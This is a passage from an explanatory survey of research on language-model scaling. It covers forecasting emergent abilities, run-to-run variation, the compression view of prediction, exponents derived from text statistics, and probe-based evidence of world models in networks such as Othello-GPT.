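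The formula for exact-match accuracy can be used to forecast, provided small models succeed occasionally. It implies that the negative logarithm of the score falls as a power law in model size. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition were 1% at 6.7 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Fitting this power law to the first two scores gives 79% for the third. This calculation was made after the third score was known, and it is sensitive to rounding. If the smallest model's true score were 0.5% or 1.5%, the forecast would be 87% or 71%. Still, the two smaller models' scores contained more information about the jump than a plot of them would suggest.

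Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They had each small model attempt a question up to 100,000 times, until it succeeded once or twice, then divided successes by attempts. This let them measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest model's score on a programming test, with an error of 0.05%. They say they could make the prediction before training the largest model. That would make it close to a registered forecast, but the prediction and the result appear in the same paper, so readers have to trust the order of events.

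Their method has two limits. It doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it measures. On some tasks, performance also improved faster with size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested whether the need to get several steps right could explain this, and concluded that it could not. They suggest that models may instead be forming several circuits for the same task.

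*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used fine-tuning to estimate the loss at which four abilities would emerge, and reports that all four estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true value. Wei's remark about the lack of evidence is therefore somewhat out of date.

Performance on multiple-choice tests has been harder to predict. The three Stanford researchers joined a larger team to study it in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. They first measured the log-probability each model gave the correct option, out of its whole vocabulary. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, this had a correlation of over 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the correct option's probability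 relative to the listed options only, the share of such questions fell to about 40%. Switching from that measure to the Brier score barely changed the share, and switching to accuracy lowered it further.

To predict a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises that of one wrong option from 0.1 to 0.4. The loss on the correct option has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong. This undercuts part of the 2023 paper, which presented the Brier score as revealing smooth and predictable improvement, because the score can remove a jump without making results on individual questions any easier to predict.

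### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

If scoring rules caused every jump, the jumps should all disappear under a suitable continuous measure. Wei and colleagues had tried several metrics, including some that give partial credit, on three BIG-bench tasks in which models write out their answers, and found the same jump under all of them. Partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score, however, which weakens this evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated one such metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, which rewards sequences of words that an answer shares with reference answers. The score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to just 0.1.

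Sudden changes in the loss are harder to attribute to the scoring rule. When LaMDA's score for converting phonetic symbols jumped, its loss on the correct answers also departed sharply from its earlier trend. Wei cites this as a change that would have been hard to predict from smaller models.

Other evidence comes from tracking individual models during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that require a single token. In one, the prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, and the model has to continue with 9. Since k is 1, the p^k argument cannot explain a jump here. Yet the probability of the correct token stayed very low for part of training, then jumped from one saved version of the model to the next as certain attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. *Evidence of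 Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as average word length and vocabulary. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds tipping points in BIG-bench scores plotted against pretraining loss.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers use a continuous score, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, separate questions by difficulty and look for internal changes that precede the jump.

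A sudden change during training does not have to produce a sudden change across model sizes. If the change tends to happen earlier in larger models, the result at each size depends on whether it happens before training stops, which can vary between runs.

### Variation between training runs

Most scaling plots show a single training run at each model size. But every run involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the training examples arrive in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can train the same model with different seeds and compare the results.

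In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add, using 200 seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one. As size increased, scores rose steadily for some seeds and jumped for others.

The average score at a given size is a mixture:

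average = q · s + (1 − q) · f

Here q is the share of runs that succeed, s is the average score of successful runs, and f is the average score of failed runs. Suppose s is 0.9, f is 0, and q is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at three successive model sizes. The average score over all runs then rises steadily from 0.18 to 0.36 to 0.54, but the most common score is 0 at the first two sizes and 0.9 at the third. Someone who trained one model of each size would see only scores of 0 or 0.9, and might report a jump at any of the sizes or even a decline.

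The addition models behaved similarly. As model size increased, the most common score jumped at a particular size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously but is still high when the model gets one token badly wrong. The clusters remained, contrary to what we would expect from the scoring view.

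There was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than the apparent one. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone looking at one run per size could easily miss this threshold and greatly overestimate the size that the ability requires.

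Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. They took the version with 500 million parameters, randomised its final attention layer and output layer in 80 ways, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form. At 10%, some copies still failed, while others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies scored about 25% or more. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, but pretraining loss showed no such clusters. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did not split at 10%. Much of this variation concerns the answer format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how models acquire the knowledge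 that the exam tests.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences where the two rules gave different results, but some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

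Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in complete language models. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, of Pythia, a family of open research models. All ten runs learned the counting task at the two largest sizes, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see how much its abilities depend on chance.

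If they do vary in this way, a forecaster would need to estimate both the probability that a run acquires an ability and how well it performs if it does, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. A failure in one small model would be weak evidence that models of that size cannot learn the task. Even an accurate forecast might give a developer only the odds that the one large model it can afford to train will acquire the ability.

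## The compression view and the statistics of text

Lossless compression saves space by giving short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. Doing this well requires good predictions, which a language model supplies. People who hold the compression view argue that this connection explains where a model's abilities come from. Their view depends on the theorem that better prediction allows better compression, and on the much less certain claim that very good compression requires finding the process that produced the data.

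### How a predictor compresses text

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how far a message can be compressed. In the ideal code, an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Language-model training uses the same quantity as its penalty. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25, an ideal code based on that model stores the word in 2 bits.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, a practical method that comes very close to this ideal. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurs, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on.

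Take an alphabet of A, B and C, and the string "CAB". The model starts by giving A and B a probability of 1/4 each and C a probability of 1/2. After C it gives A 3/4 and the others 1/8 each. After CA it gives B 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. The encoder divides each range in alphabetical order:

| Letter | Probability, given the letters before it | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1/2 | 0.5 to 1 |
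| A | 3/4 | 0.5 to 0.875 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.5625 to 0.8125 |

The final range has a width of 1/2 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/4, so the ideal length is −log₂ 1/4 = 2 bits. The encoder looks for a short binary code whose range fits inside the final one. Starting with the range from 0 to 1, each binary digit selects half of what remains, so the code 101 stands for 0.625 to 0.75, which fits. The string therefore takes 3 bits, one more than the ideal. This rounding happens once per message, so it adds little to the length of a long text. The receiver decodes the message by running the same model and checking at each step which letter's range contains the code's range. A model that always gave each letter 1/3 would need at least 4.75 bits for the same string.

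A lower loss therefore means a smaller file. Chinchilla's loss of 0.667 bits per byte on web pages means it could compress them to about 8% of their original size, since an uncompressed byte takes 8 bits. A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding the letter "e" to a passage makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 2⁻³, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this to turn gzip, a common file compressor, into a crude generator of text, images and sound.

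### Why a good compressor might have to find the process behind the data

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines every predictor anyone could write as a computer program. It gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more. The probability it gives to a text x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

where the sum runs over all the programs and q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the text. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and taking logarithms gives, for every program q,

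−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Suppose a million-bit program describes the process that produced a text of a trillion tokens. Solomonoff's predictor can then encode the whole text with at most a million bits more than the program would use, or a millionth of a bit per token, so it predicts almost as well as the program itself.

Nobody can run this predictor, because no computer can go through every possible program. The principle of minimum description length applies the same idea to models that people can build. Under this principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total when the length of its description is added to the length of the data as compressed by the model. Suppose a text contains a million sums of two three-digit numbers. A model with no knowledge of addition would need about 10 bits for each answer, or 10 million bits in all. A table of all 810,000 possible sums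 would take about 8 million bits to store, which saves little. A program that adds might take a few thousand bits. The shortest description of the text therefore includes the rule for addition, and proponents of the compression view expect training to push a model towards such rules for the same reason.

The argument has a gap, because ordinary training penalises only the errors on the text, not the length of the model. Delétang and colleagues included the model's size in their calculation. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so using it to compress a one-gigabyte file produces an output, parameters included, about 140 times larger than the original. The parameters become a small part of the comparison only when the model compresses many terabytes. Alternatively, the sender and receiver can start from the same untrained network and train it in step as the text arrives.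 The sender then transmits only the short training program and the compressed text. Measured this way, a huge network can still be a good compressor, provided it learns quickly.

### Compressing images and predicting test scores

Delétang and colleagues tested whether language models can compress data unlike what they trained on. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs and recorded speech, split it into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately. According to their abstract, Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, reduced the photographs to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Their full results give higher figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, which still beat both formats. All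 these figures exclude the size of the model.

Chinchilla compressed the photographs and speech without further training, by picking up the patterns in each chunk as it processed it. Much smaller models could not. One with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but made the photographs and speech more than twice as large. Chinchilla's success is a striking example of generalisation, and it could have turned out otherwise. But nobody had used the compression view to work out how large a text model must be to compress photographs, so if Chinchilla had failed too, defenders of the view could have said that it was still too small.

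Being good at compression also did not make Chinchilla good at every related task. When Delétang and colleagues gave it the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the rest, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. Small errors build up when a model has to continue from its own output. They acknowledge that, in theory, good compression does not strongly guarantee good samples.

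Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, examined the link between compression and abilities more directly. They measured how many bits per character 31 publicly available models from different organisations needed to compress web pages, code and mathematics papers, using recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. The correlation between average compression and average score was −0.93 (negative because fewer bits went with higher scores), and a straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

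The compressed text had to match the task for the correlation to be strong. Scores on mathematics tests correlated much less well with compression of general web pages than with compression of mathematics papers. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher on mathematics than the fitted line predicted. The researchers left them out of the fit because they had probably seen some of the test material in training.

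Later work on code found a different curve. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on newer coding models and at first saw no clear correlation. Some models scored lower because their answers were badly formatted or empty, and others had probably trained on material resembling the tests. The researchers gave every model the same brief extra training on answer formats and tested it on a wider range of tasks and programming languages. Compression then correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On this curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. The researchers suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so they fitted the shape to the results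 after the fact. The fits were also worse for single kinds of task, such as repairing faulty code, than for the average.

These correlations support the compression view only weakly. More computing power and better data improve both compression and test scores, so we would expect the two to correlate under almost any explanation of language models. Huang and colleagues studied only well-trained models, and they warn that the relationship may not hold for models in which an ability has not yet emerged. Those models matter most for predicting when an ability will emerge.

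### Which abilities, and when

The main objection to the compression view is that it is consistent with a model learning any ability that lowers the loss, in any order and at any model size. Adding, translating and finding bugs are all such abilities, because each helps to predict some text. If a model learns to add at 13 billion parameters, a defender can say that addition saved bits, and if it does not, that using the parameters for other abilities saved more.

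A rough calculation shows how little the compression view helps predict the scale at which an ability will appear. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that knowing how to add saves 7 bits on each. Learning to add then lowers the loss by 0.000007 bits per token. An ideal compressor would achieve that reduction, but whether a real network does depends on its architecture, its training method and how many larger reductions compete for its parameters, none of which the compression argument covers. In the worked example with ten ranges of compute, the view would spread probability over all ten, much like the theory that allowed the ability to appear at any scale.

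Its best-known defenders make a broader claim that partly answers this objection. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), the AI researcher Jack Rae argues that the ability to compress is closely related to the ability to generalise, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works. On this account, the view explains why training on prediction gives models general abilities, and it was never meant to predict when particular ones would appear. OpenAI's recent proposal to use log-perplexity as a measure of intelligence is similar in spirit.

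This is a reasonable defence, since a theory can explain why something happens without predicting when. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the view can forecast individual abilities. The view can still account for loss itself, where it has led to a much more exact result.

### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of text

Researchers normally find the exponent of a scaling law by training models and fitting a curve. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the open problems for a theory of deep learning. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent for training data from two properties of the text. The formula applies when a model has enough parameters that only the amount of data limits its performance.

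The derivation starts with how much earlier text helps. Let Hₙ be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal predictor who sees only the previous n tokens. It falls as n grows, towards a floor H∞ that no amount of context removes. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it falls as a power law:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

A larger γ means that the remaining uncertainty shrinks faster as the predictor looks further back.

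The other property is how strongly tokens at a distance are related. For every pair of tokens, the researchers counted how often one followed the other exactly n places later and subtracted the number expected by chance. This gives a large table for each distance. They measured the strength of the strongest pattern in each table (its largest singular value) and found that it also falls roughly as a power law:

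strength at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

A model sees only a finite sample of text, P tokens, and chance variation in the counts shrinks only as P^(−1/2), like the margin of error in an opinion poll. The model can detect a relationship at distance n only if its strength exceeds this noise, so n^(−β) has to be greater than about P^(−1/2). Solving for n gives the furthest distance at which earlier tokens are useful:

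n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Finally, the researchers assume that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within this distance. Most of its remaining excess loss then comes from the text beyond n*, which it cannot yet use. Putting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives

L(P) − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent is γ/(2β), assuming the model learns quickly enough from nearby tokens. If it didn't, that slower process would set the exponent instead, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to happen in networks with few layers. They checked the assumption in small transformers at distances of up to 12 tokens, and the loss from poor use of nearby text fell faster than the formula's overall rate.

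They applied the formula to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the fall in uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from the fall in correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Useful distance after a tenfold increase in data | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
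| Fall in excess loss after a tenfold increase in data | 35% | 28% |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. On TinyStories, ten times the data cuts the excess loss by about 35%, since 10^(−0.185) is about 0.65. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times the data on TinyStories and 136 times on WikiText.

### How well the derivation holds up

The researchers trained models from scratch on different amounts of text and measured how the loss fell. On TinyStories, the five smallest amounts gave an exponent between 0.177 and 0.195, inside the predicted range of 0.172 to 0.198. Using all twelve amounts lowered it to between 0.149 and 0.175. They expect some decline, because the formula stops applying once the useful distance approaches the longest passage the model can process. On WikiText, all eight amounts gave an exponent between 0.147 and 0.161, also inside the predicted range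 of 0.116 to 0.166.

This derivation has no free parameters, and its prediction could easily have failed. An exponent picked at random between 0.05 and 0.5 would fall in the predicted range for TinyStories about one time in 17. The predicted range for WikiText is wider, so that test is easier to pass.

The theory also predicts how learning curves for different context lengths are related. Cagnetta and colleagues drew a separate curve for each n, showing how well models predict a token from exactly n earlier ones. These curves look quite different because longer contexts need more data before they help, but they should coincide once the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They roughly did for both collections, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its measured range. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than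 the exponent alone, since a wrong theory might produce one correct number by luck. The one exception was models built like Meta's LLaMA and trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β at about 0.65. That value would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the overall loss of these models still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

The formula makes the two measurements look more independent of the models than they are. β can be calculated by counting tokens, but nobody can count every possible long context, so γ was estimated from the losses of trained models. The derivation therefore uses one property of trained models (how their loss depends on context) to predict another (how it depends on data). It is not circular, and several neural architectures and a method based on counting gave similar values of γ. But the prediction still required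 training a model first. The estimate for WikiText is also fragile, because its central value comes from only three points.

The formula describes excess loss, the part above the floor H∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues describe fitting straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The agreement may still hold. If the loss follows the uncertainty at the useful distance, and Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated γ without a floor, the omission affects both sides of the comparison. In that case the exponents describe how the whole loss falls over the tested range, and the 35% figure applies strictly to excess loss only if the floor is small.

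Even with the most data, the useful distance in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Current models can process over 100,000 tokens at once. At WikiText's value of β, extending the useful distance from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about four million times as much data, but this estimate is doubtful because correlations in WikiText start to follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say it remains open whether their theory applies at the scale of commercial models.

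The formula's main limitation is that it predicts only average loss, as other scaling laws do, and two collections of text with the same γ and β could teach quite different skills. Nobody can yet predict from the correlations in a text when a model will acquire an ability, though the idea of a useful distance might eventually help. On TinyStories, a relationship spanning 100 tokens should need about 58 times as much data to detect as one spanning 10, so abilities that depend on distant text may appear later. But the calculation uses only the strongest relationship at each distance, and a rare skill may depend on much weaker ones. The paper also mentions artificial languages in which a different kind of network learned structure from less data than this threshold would require.

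### Other explanations of the exponent

Several theories explain why loss follows a power law. Some concern the amount of data and others the size of the model, so theories that predict different exponents do not always contradict each other.

An older idea treats data as points on a curved surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space. A network learns by filling in the surface between its training examples. Halving the gaps between points takes about 4 times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and 1,024 times as many on a ten-dimensional one, so data with more dimensions should give a smaller exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens, which form no obvious surface. A supporter could look for a surface in the network's internal representations instead, but would have to measure its dimension to get a number to compare with 0.185.

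In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) starts from the power law that word frequencies follow in most languages, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones. The argument then moves to the steady growth of vocabulary in longer texts, the fall in uncertainty with context, and finally loss. This overlaps with the work of Cagnetta and colleagues, who start from the fall in uncertainty. They regard Dębowski's model of text as highly simplified and doubt that it captures long-range relationships. Other theorists derive exponents from how often a model needs each of many separate skills.

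A theory about network width makes a more precise prediction. A language model has to represent over 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in an internal space with a few thousand dimensions at most. It can do this through superposition, storing features as directions that partly overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that when many directions share a space of m dimensions, their squared overlap is typically about 1/m. If interference between features causes the errors, this part of the loss should be proportional to 1/m, which means the exponent for width is 1. If a network instead stored only the most common features and ignored the rest, the exponent would depend on how quickly feature frequencies fall, and would be close to 0 for the token frequencies found in real text.

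These two possibilities give very different values, so measurements can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which clearly favours superposition, though it is slightly below 1. They did not study how loss depends on data, so their result and the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues could both be true. It is also hard to convert the theory's prediction for width into one for total size. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew roughly as the 2.52 power of width, so an exponent of 1 for width would mean about 0.40 for parameters, somewhat above the measured 0.35. Liu and colleagues say they cannot predict the exponent for parameters because they do not know how much the number of layers contributes.

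Barkeshli and colleagues questioned whether the data need to contain power laws for a model's loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point at random. In these sequences the next token depends only on the current one, and neither the network nor the sequences contain a power law. The loss of small transformers trained on them still followed a power law. The researchers then trained models on increasingly realistic text, from sequences in which each token depended only on the one before but pairs were as frequent as in real language, to text generated by tiny language models, to ordinary web pages.

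| Training data | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves on a network | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Token pairs from real language | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer language model | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer language model | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary web pages | 0.51 | 0.35 |

(The last row used a slightly different training method. With the method used for the other rows, the exponent for model size on web pages was about 0.5.)

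The result for random moves shows that power laws in loss do not require power laws in data. It does not contradict Cagnetta and colleagues, whose formula assumes that more context keeps reducing uncertainty. With random moves, one token of context is enough, so any improvement has to come from using that token better.

The results for token pairs are harder to reconcile with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Text made from token pairs contains no long-range relationships, yet its exponent for data is almost the same as that for web pages. If the exponent for real language depends on how quickly a model can use more distant context, removing long-range relationships should change it. The discrepancy may arise because Barkeshli and colleagues used networks with only two layers for all these results, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect their theory to fail in shallow networks.

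Measured exponents also depend considerably on the fitting method. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.28 in their Chinchilla experiments. Barkeshli and colleagues used data that other researchers had extracted from the same experiments, and obtained 0.37 with the same formula and an average of 0.41 when they fitted each model size separately. These differences are larger than the gap between the values that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for TinyStories and WikiText. A fairer test would be to train deep networks on both ordinary text and token pairs, and subtract the floor in each case. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that loss should fall faster on the token pairs, so equal exponents would be strong evidence against it.

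## The world-model view

Like supporters of the compression view, supporters of the world-model view expect a good predictor to find the process behind its data, but they also expect it to track the current state of that process. For example, knowing where the pieces stand, as well as the rules, helps to predict the next move in the written record of a chess game. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Sceptics reply that a network could predict well from surface statistics, a long list of correlations that do not reflect how the text came about.

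### Probes and edits

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. To find out whether a network that processes chess moves represents the board, researchers record its activations throughout many games, train a probe to identify the piece on each square, and test the probe on new games. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations, while a non-linear probe can combine them in more complicated ways.

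Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, notes that one standard worry about this method is that the probe, rather than the model, may compute the property. In the extreme case, a large network used as a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game. Keeping the probe simple reduces this risk. Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, or on shuffled labels, and check that it fails.

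The other worry is that the property a probe reads may be a by-product of some other computation and not something the network uses. Researchers can test this by editing the activations until the probe reads a different board, then checking the network's next moves. If the network uses the representation, those moves should be legal on the edited board. Otherwise, the edit should leave them unchanged or disrupt them.

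### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change squares far from the new disc, which makes it hard to work out the state of the board from a list of moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played. Training reduced the share of its preferred next moves that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. Only 0.02% of that copy's preferred moves were illegal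 on games that were not in its training data.

Non-linear probes then recovered the board, misreading 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes misread at least 20%. The non-linear probes misread about 26% of squares in an untrained network, so their low error depended on what the network had learned in training.

In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to change one square and compared its top choices with the legal moves on the new board. The average number of mistakes fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edits tested a prediction that could easily have failed. The results on unreachable boards are especially hard to explain by memorised correlations, since no training game contained such a board.

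The worry about unused representations was justified in a smaller network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello network contained a readable representation of the board but did not use it to choose moves, while a four-layer network did. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello work on seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found further support for the hypothesis.

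### Relabelling the board

The failure of linear probes puzzled Nanda, who expected networks to store properties as directions in activation space, where a linear probe could find them. While inspecting individual neurons, Nanda noticed one that responded to opposite colours on alternate moves. This suggested that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is.

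Suppose the network stores +1 for a square holding a disc of the player to move, and −1 for one holding the opponent's. On Black's turns +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for black discs fails because the sign that represents black changes with each change of turn. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the number with whose turn it is.

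Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layer. Editing also became much simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10.

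This success was partly prediction and partly accommodation. Nanda expected some linear representation before finding one. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had separately registered the same prediction, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, had expected a truly non-linear one. But nobody had predicted the labels "mine" and "yours", which came from looking inside the network. If researchers can keep relabelling a property until a linear probe works, the general prediction is hard to refute. The edits are stronger evidence, because Nanda and colleagues chose the labels before testing what changing them would do.

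The board representation also does not account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation in these positions still changed the predicted moves to match, so the network may use both methods.

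### How a known process fixes the geometry

In the Othello work, researchers guessed which property to look for. Shai and colleagues calculated it from a theory of optimal prediction called computational mechanics. They generated training data with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability that the process is in each state. These probabilities form a belief state, a term that implies nothing about minds. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates the belief state η by Bayes' rule:

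η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another and emitting x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their main example, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

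Before any tokens arrive, each state has probability 1/3. After an A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). To update it for a B, the observer first allows for the next move. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and each of the others becomes 0.1138. Multiplying by the probability of a B in each state gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and dividing by their sum gives the belief state for AB:

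| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the points for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Its shape depends only on the probabilities that define the process, so anyone who knows them can draw it before training a network.

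Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. A map fitted to 20% of the sequences worked almost as well on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal. The fractal also formed gradually during training.

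The target shape is derived without free parameters, but the map from the network's activations onto it is fitted. As Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, on Mess3 no linear probe can show whether a network represents belief states or next-token predictions. With these settings, the probability of each token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the matching state, so a linear probe that recovers one can also recover the other. After AB, for example, the next token is A with probability 0.348.

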